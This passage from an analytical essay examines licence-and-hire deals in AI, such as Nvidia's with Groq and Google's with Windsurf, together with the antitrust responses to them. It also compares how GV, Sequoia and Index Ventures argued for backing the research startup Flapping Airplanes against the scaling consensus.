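The phrase could also refer to startups that have made licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. This reading fits the word "vehicles" better, because the startup's owners are paid through the licence. It also fits the timing, since Nvidia and the chip designer Groq announced the largest such deal on 24 December 2025, five weeks before GV's essay. GV may have meant both kinds of startup, and some companies have been one and then the other.

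### How a licence-and-hire deal works

American lawyers call these deals "reverse acquihires". In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a startup mainly to get its staff. In a reverse acquihire, the company hires the staff and licenses the technology, but the startup remains a separate company.

The large company pays the startup for a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the startup free to use the technology and to license it to others. It also offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants. The startup then passes much of the fee to its shareholders, who are paid roughly as they would have been in a sale. The remaining company has its name, some customers, some cash, the employees who didn't get an offer and usually a new chief executive. The Federation of American Scientists describes such companies as often hollowed out.

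A purchase of the same size would have to go through merger review. Under US law, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of mergers above a certain size, which is $133.9 million for 2026 according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). They must then wait, normally for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate further, and a full investigation can take a year. The duty to notify covers purchases of shares or assets, but not employment contracts or, generally, non-exclusive licences, since the startup keeps the technology. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the main test in antitrust law is whether control of a company has changed hands, and such a licence doesn't transfer it.

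The agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody reported. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The test looks at future effects, according to an article from the state attorneys general's association, NAAG, so a startup with a tiny market share might matter because of what it could have become. But a deal is hard to undo months later if the researchers have moved, because a court can't order them back to their old jobs as it could order a company to sell a factory.

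### Four deals

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI with two partners in 2022, and in 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion to train its own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI, along with other Inflection employees. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. The institute reports that 70 employees left for Microsoft, while FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* gives about 70% of the staff. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The remaining company turned to business customers, and by the end of 2024 its new chief executive had said that it would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

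Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024. The chatbot company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021, and Shazeer was one of the inventors of the Transformer. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence and hired both men back, along with about 30 of their roughly 130 employees. Character.AI, which had trained its own models, kept its popular app but said it would make more use of other companies' models. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training leading models had become "insanely expensive".

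Most of Windsurf's customers came for a programming tool that ran on the large labs' models. OpenAI had planned to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through in July 2025, and Google immediately paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others. TechCrunch reported that roughly half the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people who moved. About 250 employees stayed with the product. Three days after the Google deal, Cognition, which makes a rival programming agent, bought the rest of the company. Within a month it had laid off 30 of the remaining employees and offered the others money to leave.

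Groq was unusual because it designed chips rather than training large models. Its chips were for inference, or running finished models, and competed with Nvidia's. Newspapers put the price of its deal with Nvidia at $20 billion, but TheEnergyMag, drawing on Nvidia's annual report, gives $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. Groq announced that its founder, Jonathan Ross, would join Nvidia along with its president and other staff, and that the company would stay independent under a new chief executive.

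In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any particular asset and includes the value of a trained workforce. On these figures, about 85% of the price was for something other than the licensed technology. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it has acquired a business. This makes the deal look a lot like a purchase, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia broke the law, because the accounting definition of a business differs from the legal test for a merger.

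Groq survived by changing its business. It raised $350 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its $6.9 billion valuation of a year earlier, as Dina (2026) reports in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*. Nvidia joined the round. CFi.CN's *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026) adds that Groq had gone from developing its own chips to running a cloud service mainly on Nvidia's. Groq had thus gone from competing with Nvidia to being its customer in eight months. Its shareholders had little reason to object to the lower valuation, since it came on top of Nvidia's $17 billion.

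Google, GV's sister company, made two of these four deals and paid about $5 billion for them. If GV meant licence-and-hire deals, Alphabet was one of the main companies turning startups into licensing vehicles, and GV's essay leaves that out. The complaint could still be right, but the omission suggests that GV either meant the resellers or preferred not to examine the role of Alphabet, its only source of money.

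### The regulators' response

British regulators went furthest in treating one of these deals as a merger. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority ruled that it had the power to investigate Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission stopped considering a review that month, after member states withdrew their requests for one.

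American officials were slower. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was looking at whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. In January 2026, shortly before GV's essay appeared, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would examine such deals more closely. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports officials' concerns that companies are avoiding the duty to notify and crippling young competitors without buying them. Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to both agencies to urge action on deals involving Windsurf and Groq, among others. By March, the FTC's top antitrust official was saying that these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

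The Groq deal has drawn the most serious known inquiry. The Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The investigation was still open in September 2026. The department could impose a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day, a penalty for failing to notify regulators would have reached about $14 million by the time of the report, less than 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay.

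Nvidia does not seem to have been deterred. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion to license software from Poolside, a startup that trains models for programming, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Poolside told its investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition". The terms are better for the startup than those of the 2024 deals, because all three founders are staying and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion in the company. Even so, Poolside plans to pay all $6 billion to its investors.

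### Whether the belief in scale caused the deals

Antitrust law helps explain why these deals took the form of licences. Ferguson blames the Biden administration's strict enforcement for driving companies to this workaround, according to Suresh (2026), in *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*. That view suits an official of the next administration, and it can't be the whole story, because Google's deal with Windsurf and all of Nvidia's came after Biden left office. Speed probably matters as much. Google hired Windsurf's leaders on the day OpenAI's offer collapsed, which it could not have done if it had needed approval first.

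The law doesn't explain why the startups agreed. For Inflection and Character.AI, the obvious reason is the cost of compute, and GV has a point here. Adept gave a similar reason when its founders and about two thirds of its staff went to Amazon in June 2024. It said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant giving much of its attention to fundraising. All three had tried to compete by training bigger models and found that they couldn't afford to.

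Whether that makes the *belief* in scale responsible depends on whether the belief was true. Small labs fell behind because larger training runs produced better models. If no cheaper method was available in 2024, Inflection would have struggled whatever anyone believed about general intelligence. If a cheaper method was available, and the industry missed it because nobody was looking, GV is right that the damage was avoidable. It is unclear from the deals which is true, and as of January 2026 nobody had shown that such a method existed.

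Windsurf and Groq fit GV's explanation less well. Google wanted people who could build a good programming tool, and Nvidia wanted people who could design a fast chip for running models. Those skills would have been valuable even if the models had learned from a thousandth of the data. Large technology companies were also buying startups for their engineers long before scaling laws were known.

The same competition has also brought funding to many new research companies. Nvidia's spending on shares in private companies rose from $1.5 billion to $17.5 billion in its last fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026), and some of that went to AI developers that buy its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, speaks of a "golden age" of new labs in Nvidia's August 2026 results, though he has a commercial interest in saying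 so because Nvidia sells them equipment. Licence-and-hire deals probably help these companies raise money, because they give investors a way to be repaid even if the research fails. An investor in Flapping Airplanes, which itself plans to sell its technology, could reasonably have counted on the same protection, because a larger company might want to license that technology and hire its small, talented staff.

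## What GV argued in "Better Wings", early 2026

GV's essay is only about 600 words long, and nearly a third of those words go to praising the founders. In the rest GV criticizes the large labs, predicts where the next advance in AI will come from and lists the other investors. It never sets the argument out in order, but the steps seem to be these:

1. The large labs believe that general intelligence will follow from more power, compute and data.
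2. They have trained models on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime, and the models still lack human "fluidity, efficiency, and robustness".
3. The next big advance will therefore come from a different approach and not from a bigger cluster, meaning a larger group of linked computers.
4. Breakthroughs come from brilliant, risk-taking teams that attack the assumptions of their field.
5. Flapping Airplanes has such a team.
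6. Investors who backed the large labs have backed this company too, so there must be plenty of room for newcomers.

GV concludes that "pure research plays" will produce the next generation of "category-defining companies".

GV supports two of these claims with facts. It names four companies that came out of Ben Spector's incubator as evidence for the team, and it names the other investors. It gives only a general impression of the models' weaknesses and cites no test results. It asserts the rest without quoting anyone at a lab, giving an example of a breakthrough or explaining why a bigger cluster couldn't produce the next one.

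GV also gives no reason to think the founders will find a new method before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does, which is a central gap in its argument. Even if the next advance needs such a method and the founders are brilliant, it doesn't follow that they will find it first.

### What the labs are supposed to believe

GV writes that anyone who looked inside the major labs would see "a marvel of engineering but a stagnation of philosophy". By "philosophy" it seems to mean the labs' assumptions about where intelligence comes from. The criticism has some merit. In January 2026 all the large labs were training big transformers to predict what comes next and then improving them with reinforcement learning, and they described the process publicly in much the same way. But people in a field also converge on a method when it works. Airliners, for example, have kept roughly the same layout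 since the 1960s while becoming much safer and cheaper to fly. The labs were also still producing new ideas. OpenAI had introduced training models to reason at length only 16 months earlier.

GV describes the labs' belief as "strictly an economic equation" in which "more power and compute + more data = more intelligence". This is a caricature of the scaling laws, which predict pretraining loss rather than intelligence. Their constants also depend on how a lab trains its models, so a better method would change them. GV's equation leaves out training methods, which makes the labs appear to have stopped looking for better ones.

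Without the word "strictly", GV's description would roughly fit what Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said in public, but not what Demis Hassabis has said.

GV could have found people who talk about scale as a faith. In December 2025 Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described what he called the "Compute Theory of Everything" in an essay excerpted in the blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026). Albanie believed that "every engineer must walk the road to Damascus in their own time", and had watched colleagues who were publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 come round in 2025. So "orthodoxy" is not an outlandish word for the mood in some AI labs. But Albanie's converts changed their minds after seeing what large models could do in subjects they knew well, whereas people who follow a dogma are supposed to hold it whatever they see.

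GV acknowledges that the labs' approach has created "tremendous economic value", then complains about the arms race and the "licensing vehicles". Even if both complaints are fair, they don't support the prediction that follows, because scaling could be bad for universities and small companies and still lead to general intelligence.

### The prediction about bigger clusters

The essay attributes to the founders the view that the path to true intelligence requires new approaches and "not just larger clusters". GV itself goes further, arguing that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster".

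Hardly anyone disputes the milder version. Hassabis agreed with it, as did most of the researchers who answered the 2025 survey on scaling. Oddly, GV puts it under the heading "The Anti-Consensus Bet". GV also calls it "a contrarian truth in Silicon Valley" that fundamental research still matters, even though Meta had reportedly agreed to pay one researcher $250 million.

The stronger version is contrarian, but GV's only evidence for it is the comparison between models and people, which depends on what counts as data. A model reads far more words than a person does, but GV writes of more data than a human "perceives", which ought to include what people see. Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). Meta trained its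 Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 trillion bytes at around four bytes each, so by this measure a small child has taken in nearly twice as much data as the model. Much of what reaches the eye is repetition, so the figure exaggerates how much a child has to learn from, but GV's claim is clearly true only if "data" means text.

The weaknesses of one generation of models are also poor evidence about the next. In 2024 GPT-4o failed most of the problems on an olympiad qualifying exam, and months later o1 solved most of them. To show that a lack of robustness is different, GV would need a reason why more compute can't fix it. Ilya Sutskever had offered such a reason two months earlier, when he complained that large models generalise much worse than people do, but GV doesn't use his argument or any other.

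GV also doesn't say when the "next leap" will come or how to recognise it. If a larger model did something astonishing, GV could reply that this wasn't the leap it meant. And since GV accepts that developing a new paradigm takes a team "years of grinding", it could respond to a lack of results from Flapping Airplanes by asking for more time.

### Where breakthroughs have come from

GV argues that, historically, the greatest breakthroughs have come from "high-agency, exceptionally brilliant teams" that attack a field's basic assumptions, rather than from people "optimizing the status quo". It doesn't claim that these teams have to be small or work outside large companies, although a reader could easily infer that from the contrast with the labs.

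The best example for GV's argument is probably the image-recognition program AlexNet. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered it in the field's main competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had abandoned its hand-designed methods for neural networks. The three had trained AlexNet on just two gaming graphics cards. But they challenged the field's assumptions partly by scaling up, because their network was a larger version of a 1980s design, with some important improvements, trained on faster chips and 1.2 million labelled images.

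The transformer came from a small team that challenged a basic assumption without a giant cluster, as GV describes, but that team worked inside Google, one of the biggest companies in the world. Its eight members published the design in 2017, when the leading translation programs mostly processed a sentence one word after another. They dropped word-by-word processing and relied on attention, a technique that lets a network weigh every word against every other word at once. Researchers in Montreal had introduced attention three years earlier as an addition to the older design. The largest model in the Google paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

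Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is harder to reconcile with GV's picture of the labs. In 2020 it achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's main blind test, far ahead of its rivals. It had only about 170,000 known protein structures to learn from, and the final training took less than two weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. DeepMind achieved this largely by designing a new network for the problem. DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, did what GV thinks large labs have stopped doing, though five years before GV wrote.

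GPT-3 counts against the claim more directly. OpenAI kept most of its previous model's design and made the model more than 100 times larger, which is very close to optimizing the status quo. The result could do many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, which surprised most of the field. GV might answer, correctly, that betting so much on size attacked the assumptions of 2020. But if scaling also counts as "attacking assumptions", the history no longer supports one approach over the other.

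Even the research group where Ben Spector trained is known partly for improving what already exists. In 2022 Chris Ré and four colleagues published FlashAttention, which gives exactly the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of a chip's main memory. It made transformers faster to train and is now widely used.

All these cases are successes, which people remember more readily than failures. GV doesn't mention brilliant teams that attacked a field's assumptions and failed, but an investor needs to count those too to know how often such teams succeed. Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010, tried to build brain-inspired AI that would learn from very little data, and raised more than $100 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. In 2017 it published a program for reading distorted text that needed 300 times less data than a rival neural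 network on one test. The company never developed this work into general intelligence. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics-software company bought Vicarious, and some of its researchers went to DeepMind.

One failure is weak evidence about Flapping Airplanes, which has different people, a different plan and much better chips. But Vicarious resembles Flapping Airplanes more closely than Google's translation researchers do, and GV's version of history leaves out examples like it.

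### Why this team and not a large lab

GV comes closest to an answer when it says that Flapping Airplanes hires people who have not yet absorbed the labs' beliefs. A better answer would be about incentives. At a large lab, a researcher with an idea that might fail for five years has to compete for chips with a colleague who can make the current models 5% cheaper to train, and may well lose. A company with no models to sell doesn't have that problem, at least until its investors become impatient.

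A large lab, though, can pursue many unlikely projects at once. If Hassabis was right that half of Google DeepMind's effort went to innovation, many times more people were looking for new methods there than the 11 at Flapping Airplanes. They could also test a promising result on a large model much sooner. They may all have been looking in the same places, but GV would have to show that.

Finding the method would not be enough to repay the investors either. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI did more to turn it into a popular product, and by 2023 all eight of the transformer's inventors had left Google. This should encourage startups, because the company with the idea and the most money doesn't always win. But if a startup's main asset is an idea, labs with far more compute could copy it. The inventors of AlexNet avoided that problem by forming a company and selling it to Google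 a few months after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

GV also does not discuss the price. Whether Flapping Airplanes was a good investment at $1.5 billion is a separate question from whether its founders are right about AI.

### The investors' stakes in the large labs

Under the heading "A Coalition of Conviction", GV writes that "the very firms who backed incumbent AI Labs" are also backing Flapping Airplanes, and that this "tells you everything you need to know". The first claim is mostly correct, though the four firms' holdings differ considerably.

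Alphabet, which supplies all of GV's money, has the most at stake. It owns Google DeepMind outright and has a large stake in Anthropic. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in March 2025. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google held 13.4%, worth about $147 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Google's shares carry no voting rights. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, so Alphabet profits from the demand for compute whichever lab's models turn out best.

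Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021 and joined several later rounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). It also invested in Elon Musk's xAI. In the same month as GV's essay, Sequoia was about to make its first major investment in Anthropic, according to Techzine's *Sequoia looking to invest in Anthropic despite OpenAI, xAI involvement*. A few months later, it and three other firms led a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

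Menlo Ventures, another of Anthropic's backers, needed more money for Anthropic in 2024 than an ordinary venture fund could supply, so it pooled money from many smaller investors in a single $750 million entity that it controlled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Also in 2024, it started a $100 million fund with Anthropic for young companies, which receive credits to use Anthropic's models. On one reading of GV's phrase, Menlo was therefore financing "licensing vehicles" itself.

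Index Ventures fits the description least well. It made a seed investment in Mistral, a French company that trains its own large models, and invested again later, according to Andre's *Mistral*. It also led an early round for Cohere, a Canadian developer. Both companies make general-purpose language models, but neither has trained models at the scale of the three large labs. It is unclear whether Index owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

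GV takes this overlap as a sign of confidence in newcomers. It could equally be a hedge. An investor with a lot of money in companies that depend on scaling has good reason to put a smaller amount into a company that might make scaling unnecessary, even if it thinks that outcome is unlikely.

At the seed price, an investor could reasonably buy shares in Flapping Airplanes while believing that the large labs were almost certainly right. In January 2026 Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of about $350 billion, Techzine reported. If Flapping Airplanes reached that value, it would be worth 233 times its seed valuation. If later share sales halved a seed investor's percentage stake, the investor would get back about 117 times its money. Assuming that failure returns nothing, the investment would break even with a chance of success a little under 1%. To triple its money on average, the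 investor would need a chance of about 2.6%.

Shared backing had also become too common to reveal much about any one company. Venture firms used to avoid investing in direct competitors, but by September 2026 at least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One investor told the New York Times, the Inquirer's source, that few large funds wanted to admit they had missed both. Mascarenhas writes in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* that backing rival model developers "looks a little like buying an index fund", which doesn't express a view about each company in the index.

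There are also signs of real conviction. Cahn writes that he met nearly every candidate whom Flapping Airplanes interviewed, which is a lot of time to spend on an investment made only as a hedge. A firm can also hedge its bet on scaling and still choose the founders it most believes in. The overlap supports GV's modest claim that experienced investors see room for another large winner in AI, but it is not evidence that the winner will use less data or smaller clusters.

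Treating the agreement of these four well-known venture firms as proof is also in tension with GV's opening warning that consensus is "rarely where the future is built". Anthropic's history better supports the warning. More than 20 firms turned the company down when it was new, according to one of its investors, and venture capitalists tended to dismiss it as a science project.

### What GV left out

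The most surprising omission is data efficiency, the problem that Flapping Airplanes exists to solve. GV lists "efficiency" among the qualities of human intelligence and complains about how much data models need, but it never says that the company aims to reduce that amount. It writes instead of a "drawing board", "new approaches" and a new "airframe". Someone who read only GV's essay would learn what the company opposes but little about what it plans to do. On the same day, Index Ventures wrote that the founders believe models could be "orders of magnitude more data-efficient".

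GV gives no technical plan, which is understandable because Flapping Airplanes was still choosing its experiments. GV also doesn't explain why the labs believe in scale, which is harder to excuse. It calls the belief a "dogma" but doesn't mention the evidence that persuaded people to accept it, namely the scaling laws and the years of improving models that followed.

The essay also doesn't mention Alphabet, Google or DeepMind. GV discloses the connection elsewhere on its website, where it names Alphabet as its only source of money and claims the "freedom to invest in direct competitors". It has also promoted DeepMind's researchers. GV's *Dave Munichiello on Investing in AI’s Future* (2023) refers to a podcast episode with one of them, and in July 2025 GV posted a video of insights from DeepMind on how AI gets smart. Many people who read venture firms' announcements would know all this. Still,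 GV could have said in one sentence that its owner runs one of "the major AI labs" it was accusing of stagnation and held a large share of another.

"Better Wings" is a 600-word announcement and recruiting notice, so readers wouldn't expect a literature review, and a technical plan might have helped competitors. GV almost certainly knew the company's aim, since Index and Sequoia both described it in their own essays, but it chose to lead with the disagreement over scale. That may have helped recruiting, since a young researcher is more likely to remember a challenge to an orthodoxy than a ratio of tokens.

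The phrase "scale orthodoxy" drew very little published response. No large lab seems to have answered it, and the wider debate has used other terms, such as Sutskever's "age of scaling". In an interview, Aidan Smith called the brain "an existence proof" that other algorithms are possible and said that there is "not just one orthodoxy". His position is milder than GV's because it allows that the labs' method may work too.

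## How Sequoia and Index explained the same investment, January 2026

David Cahn's essay for Sequoia centres on data efficiency, which GV left out. "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it," Cahn writes, and he concludes that data, not compute, now limits further scaling. More chips won't help much if there is no new text to train on, so somebody has to build a model that learns more from the same text. Whether or not Cahn is right, his argument explains why an investor would pick Flapping Airplanes in particular, which GV's complaint about orthodoxy doesn't.

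### Scaling and research

Cahn sorts opinion in AI into two schools. The scaling school wants to spend as much as the economy can spare on enlarging today's language models, hoping this leads to general intelligence. The research school thinks general intelligence is two or three breakthroughs away and wants to fund long projects that might produce them. He doesn't say what the breakthroughs are or where the number comes from. Demis Hassabis had guessed one or two, but later in 2026 he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

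In Cahn's account, a lab that puts compute first cares most about the size of its cluster and favours work that produces results in one to two years. A lab that puts research first takes on projects with different timescales, including some that need five to ten years, and accepts that most will fail.

The arithmetic behind this is sound, but the result depends on how many projects a lab runs and whether they are independent. If a lab runs 20 projects, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With five projects it is only 23%. Flapping Airplanes had 11 people at its launch, so it was probably running closer to five. Its projects also all assume that machines can learn from far less data, so if that is wrong they will tend to fail together. A large lab can run more projects, though Cahn would reply that its managers won't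 choose these ones. He quotes one of his earlier essays on how corporate politics favours fashionable ideas over radical ones that take years to prove.

Unlike GV, Cahn also concedes that the divide between the schools is "far from absolute", because breakthroughs make spending on compute more efficient and researchers need chips to find breakthroughs. On this view, the schools disagree about how to divide a budget rather than about what intelligence is, and Hassabis, with his even split between scaling and innovation, is somewhere in the middle. The concession is also hard to reconcile with GV's prediction that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster", because if research needs chips, the next leap may well come from a new idea tested on a bigger cluster.

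### Doctoral students and young researchers

Cahn worries that the scaling boom could delay general intelligence. The large labs hire people who would otherwise have done doctorates and put them to work on scaling, which leaves fewer people to look for the fundamental advances that scaling may need.

There is decent evidence that universities are losing these people. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 paper that modelled the careers behind nearly seven million publications. The paper found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. This compares two extremes, so it exaggerates the effect of youth alone. It also doesn't cover what the researchers did next, and some may have gone on to do fundamental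 work in industry, as the people behind OpenAI's reasoning models did.

Flapping Airplanes is an odd remedy for the problem, since it hires from the same group. Cahn himself says its recruits would once have started a doctorate or joined a quantitative trading firm. The company offers them something like a doctorate, with independence and long time horizons, at a salary closer to Big Tech's. That may preserve the kind of research Cahn cares about, but it doesn't help the universities.

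He calls it the "young person's AGI lab" for two reasons. He says young people have always been the ones to unlock fundamental science, and cites Einstein, who was 26 in his "Miracle Year" of 1905. He also says anyone smart and ambitious can learn to do AI research.

"Always" is wrong, since Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three people behind AlexNet, was 64 at the time. In 2011 the economists Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied 525 Nobel laureates and found that by the end of the twentieth century prizewinning work before the age of 30 had almost disappeared. But they found a burst of such work by very young physicists in the 1920s and 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new and older colleagues' knowledge was worth less. Cahn's bet on youth is reasonable if AI is about to change in a similar way, but that change is what he is trying to establish.

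Cahn also describes two motives in AI that he finds coherent. The profit motive should guide people who build applications, because businesses and consumers use far less AI than existing models would allow. The AGI motive is the belief that people, having made one kind of machine intelligence, should push it further, and he calls Flapping Airplanes a "pure play" on that motive. Sequoia presumably still wants to profit from the investment, but Cahn's only explanation of how it will is that progress towards general intelligence is likely to be extremely valuable.

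### Cahn's earlier essays

Cahn came to this view by way of finance. In September 2023 he asked where the revenue was that would justify the spending on AI chips, and he has updated the sum roughly every year since. The method is in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, from June 2024. He takes Nvidia's annual rate of data-centre revenue and doubles it, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles it again, because whoever rents out or uses the chips needs a gross margin of 50%:

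required revenue = Nvidia's data-centre revenue × 2 × 2.

A $600 billion requirement implies Nvidia revenue of about $150 billion a year. Even with generous guesses about what the big technology companies would earn from AI, he found a $500 billion shortfall. He also attacked the "delusion" that general intelligence was coming tomorrow and that everyone should therefore stockpile chips.

That essay is about whether chip buyers will get their money back, and a company can lose money on a data centre even if it trains an excellent model there. Cahn didn't yet claim that scaling was failing technically. He moved towards that claim a year later in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, where he wrote that 2025 had shown that large clusters alone are insufficient. He argued that compute had become more abundant and that talent was "the new bottleneck", citing Meta's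 hiring and a new group of labs that advertised their people instead of their clusters. One of these labs was Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, in which Sequoia was an investor.

Cahn's *AI in 2026*, from December 2025, predicted a "Year of Delays". He wrote that general intelligence would not arrive before the 2030s, citing Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever, and that the big companies' data centres might be outdated by then. He called this timeline "the new consensus", which fits poorly with GV's description of him as "ever-contrarian". He also expected shortages of advanced chips, generators, cooling units and skilled builders.

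Cahn named talent as the bottleneck in June, warned of shortages of chips and construction in December, and blamed data in January. These explanations can all be true, because a shortage of text limits pretraining, a shortage of chips limits everything a lab does, including serving customers, and talented people might relieve either shortage. But a reader of the December essay would be surprised to read a month later that compute wasn't the problem.

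Cahn's scepticism about the finances has since softened. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) put the required revenue at $1.5 trillion in July, but he also saw a clearer way to earn it, through AI that writes software. Anthropic's revenue was rumoured to be running at $60 billion a year, and agents that can work on long tasks had accelerated spending again.

His colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, both partners at the firm, were more impatient. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, which they wrote, announced that "AGI is here, now". It came out on 14 January, according to Climateer Investing's *Sequoia Capital* (2026). They define general intelligence as the ability to figure things out, and their main example is coding agents, which keep working, detect their mistakes and try again. They project that agents will reliably do work that would take an expert a day by 2028 and a century by 2037. Huang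 also likens the scaling of the transformer to the discovery of fire on her page on the firm's website, Sequoia Capital's *Sonya Huang*.

Two weeks later the same firm published Cahn's view that the field may still need two or three breakthroughs. The contradiction is partly a matter of definition, since Cahn doesn't define general intelligence and Grady and Huang define it very loosely. The firm has also invested on both sides, so it doesn't have to settle the question.

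### Index's essay

Shardul Shah and Mark Xu wrote Index's announcement, which is mostly about friendship. Xu knew Asher Spector from Harvard and his brother Ben through the incubator Prod. After a long walk with Ben, Shah called Xu to say, "Ben Spector is a sensation." When Asher later mentioned that the brothers might start a company, Xu texted Shah that he could physically feel his excitement. Shah and Xu also report the reactions of founders who met the brothers at Index events, including "wow".

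They describe Ben as someone who enlarges other people's ambitions and Asher as the analytical one, who listens and changes his mind when he meets new evidence. The description is warm but also informative, because investors who have watched two people for years know things about them that no interview would reveal. However, friends are also poorly placed to notice faults.

Only one of Index Ventures' nine paragraphs concerns the technical idea. Index writes that people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data models use, which suggests that there are undiscovered ways of learning. Finding them will probably take freedom to pursue radical ideas without committing to a single technical path at the start. Shah and Xu neither claim that data is running out nor attack the large labs. They mention researchers at leading labs only as people who ask Ben for advice. They also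 describe a team that pairs "world-class researchers" with young talent, which is a more conventional plan than building a lab around young people.

Index Ventures and Cahn open with nearly the same idea, that some founders are worth backing whatever they decide to build. Investors often say this, and it is often sensible at the seed stage because plans change. But it means neither firm had to be persuaded about data efficiency before it invested.

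| | GV | Cahn for Sequoia | Index Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with current AI | It lacks human fluidity, efficiency and robustness | It learns very inefficiently | It needs far more data than people do |
| The bottleneck | Belief in scale, and so a lack of new approaches | Data | Undiscovered ways of learning |
| Why this team | Brilliant risk-takers who don't yet believe in scale | Raw young talent, and Ben Spector's eye for it | Years of acquaintance, and the brothers' complementary skills |
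| Time horizon | "Years", with no figure | 5 to 10 years for some projects | Long-term, with no figure |
| The large labs | Marvels of engineering with stagnant ideas | Too focused on short-term gains and famous names | No criticism |

Index invested in the same company on the same day without accusing anyone of dogma, so the investment didn't depend on GV's critique. Sequoia was the only one of the three firms to base its case on a claim about the state of the field that outsiders could check at the time.

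### Is data really the bottleneck?

Taken literally, Cahn's line about the internet is too strong. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest amounts any developer has disclosed. That is 12% of the 300 trillion tokens of useful public text that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. But good text is scarcer than text overall, and Alibaba was already working hard to get more of it, using one model to extract text from PDFs and others to write new textbooks, questions and code.

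A hard limit on data should also have slowed progress, since in the scaling formula even an infinitely large model can't get below a certain loss on a fixed amount of text. Well into 2026, Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Labs have used all three of the main ways around a shortage of public text.

**Synthetic data** is text that a model generates to train other models. The danger is that this text contains nothing the first model hadn't already learned. Andrej Karpathy raises a related problem in one of the interviews that Cahn relies on. According to the summary in Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, generated text lacks diversity, and a model that trains on too much of it gets worse.

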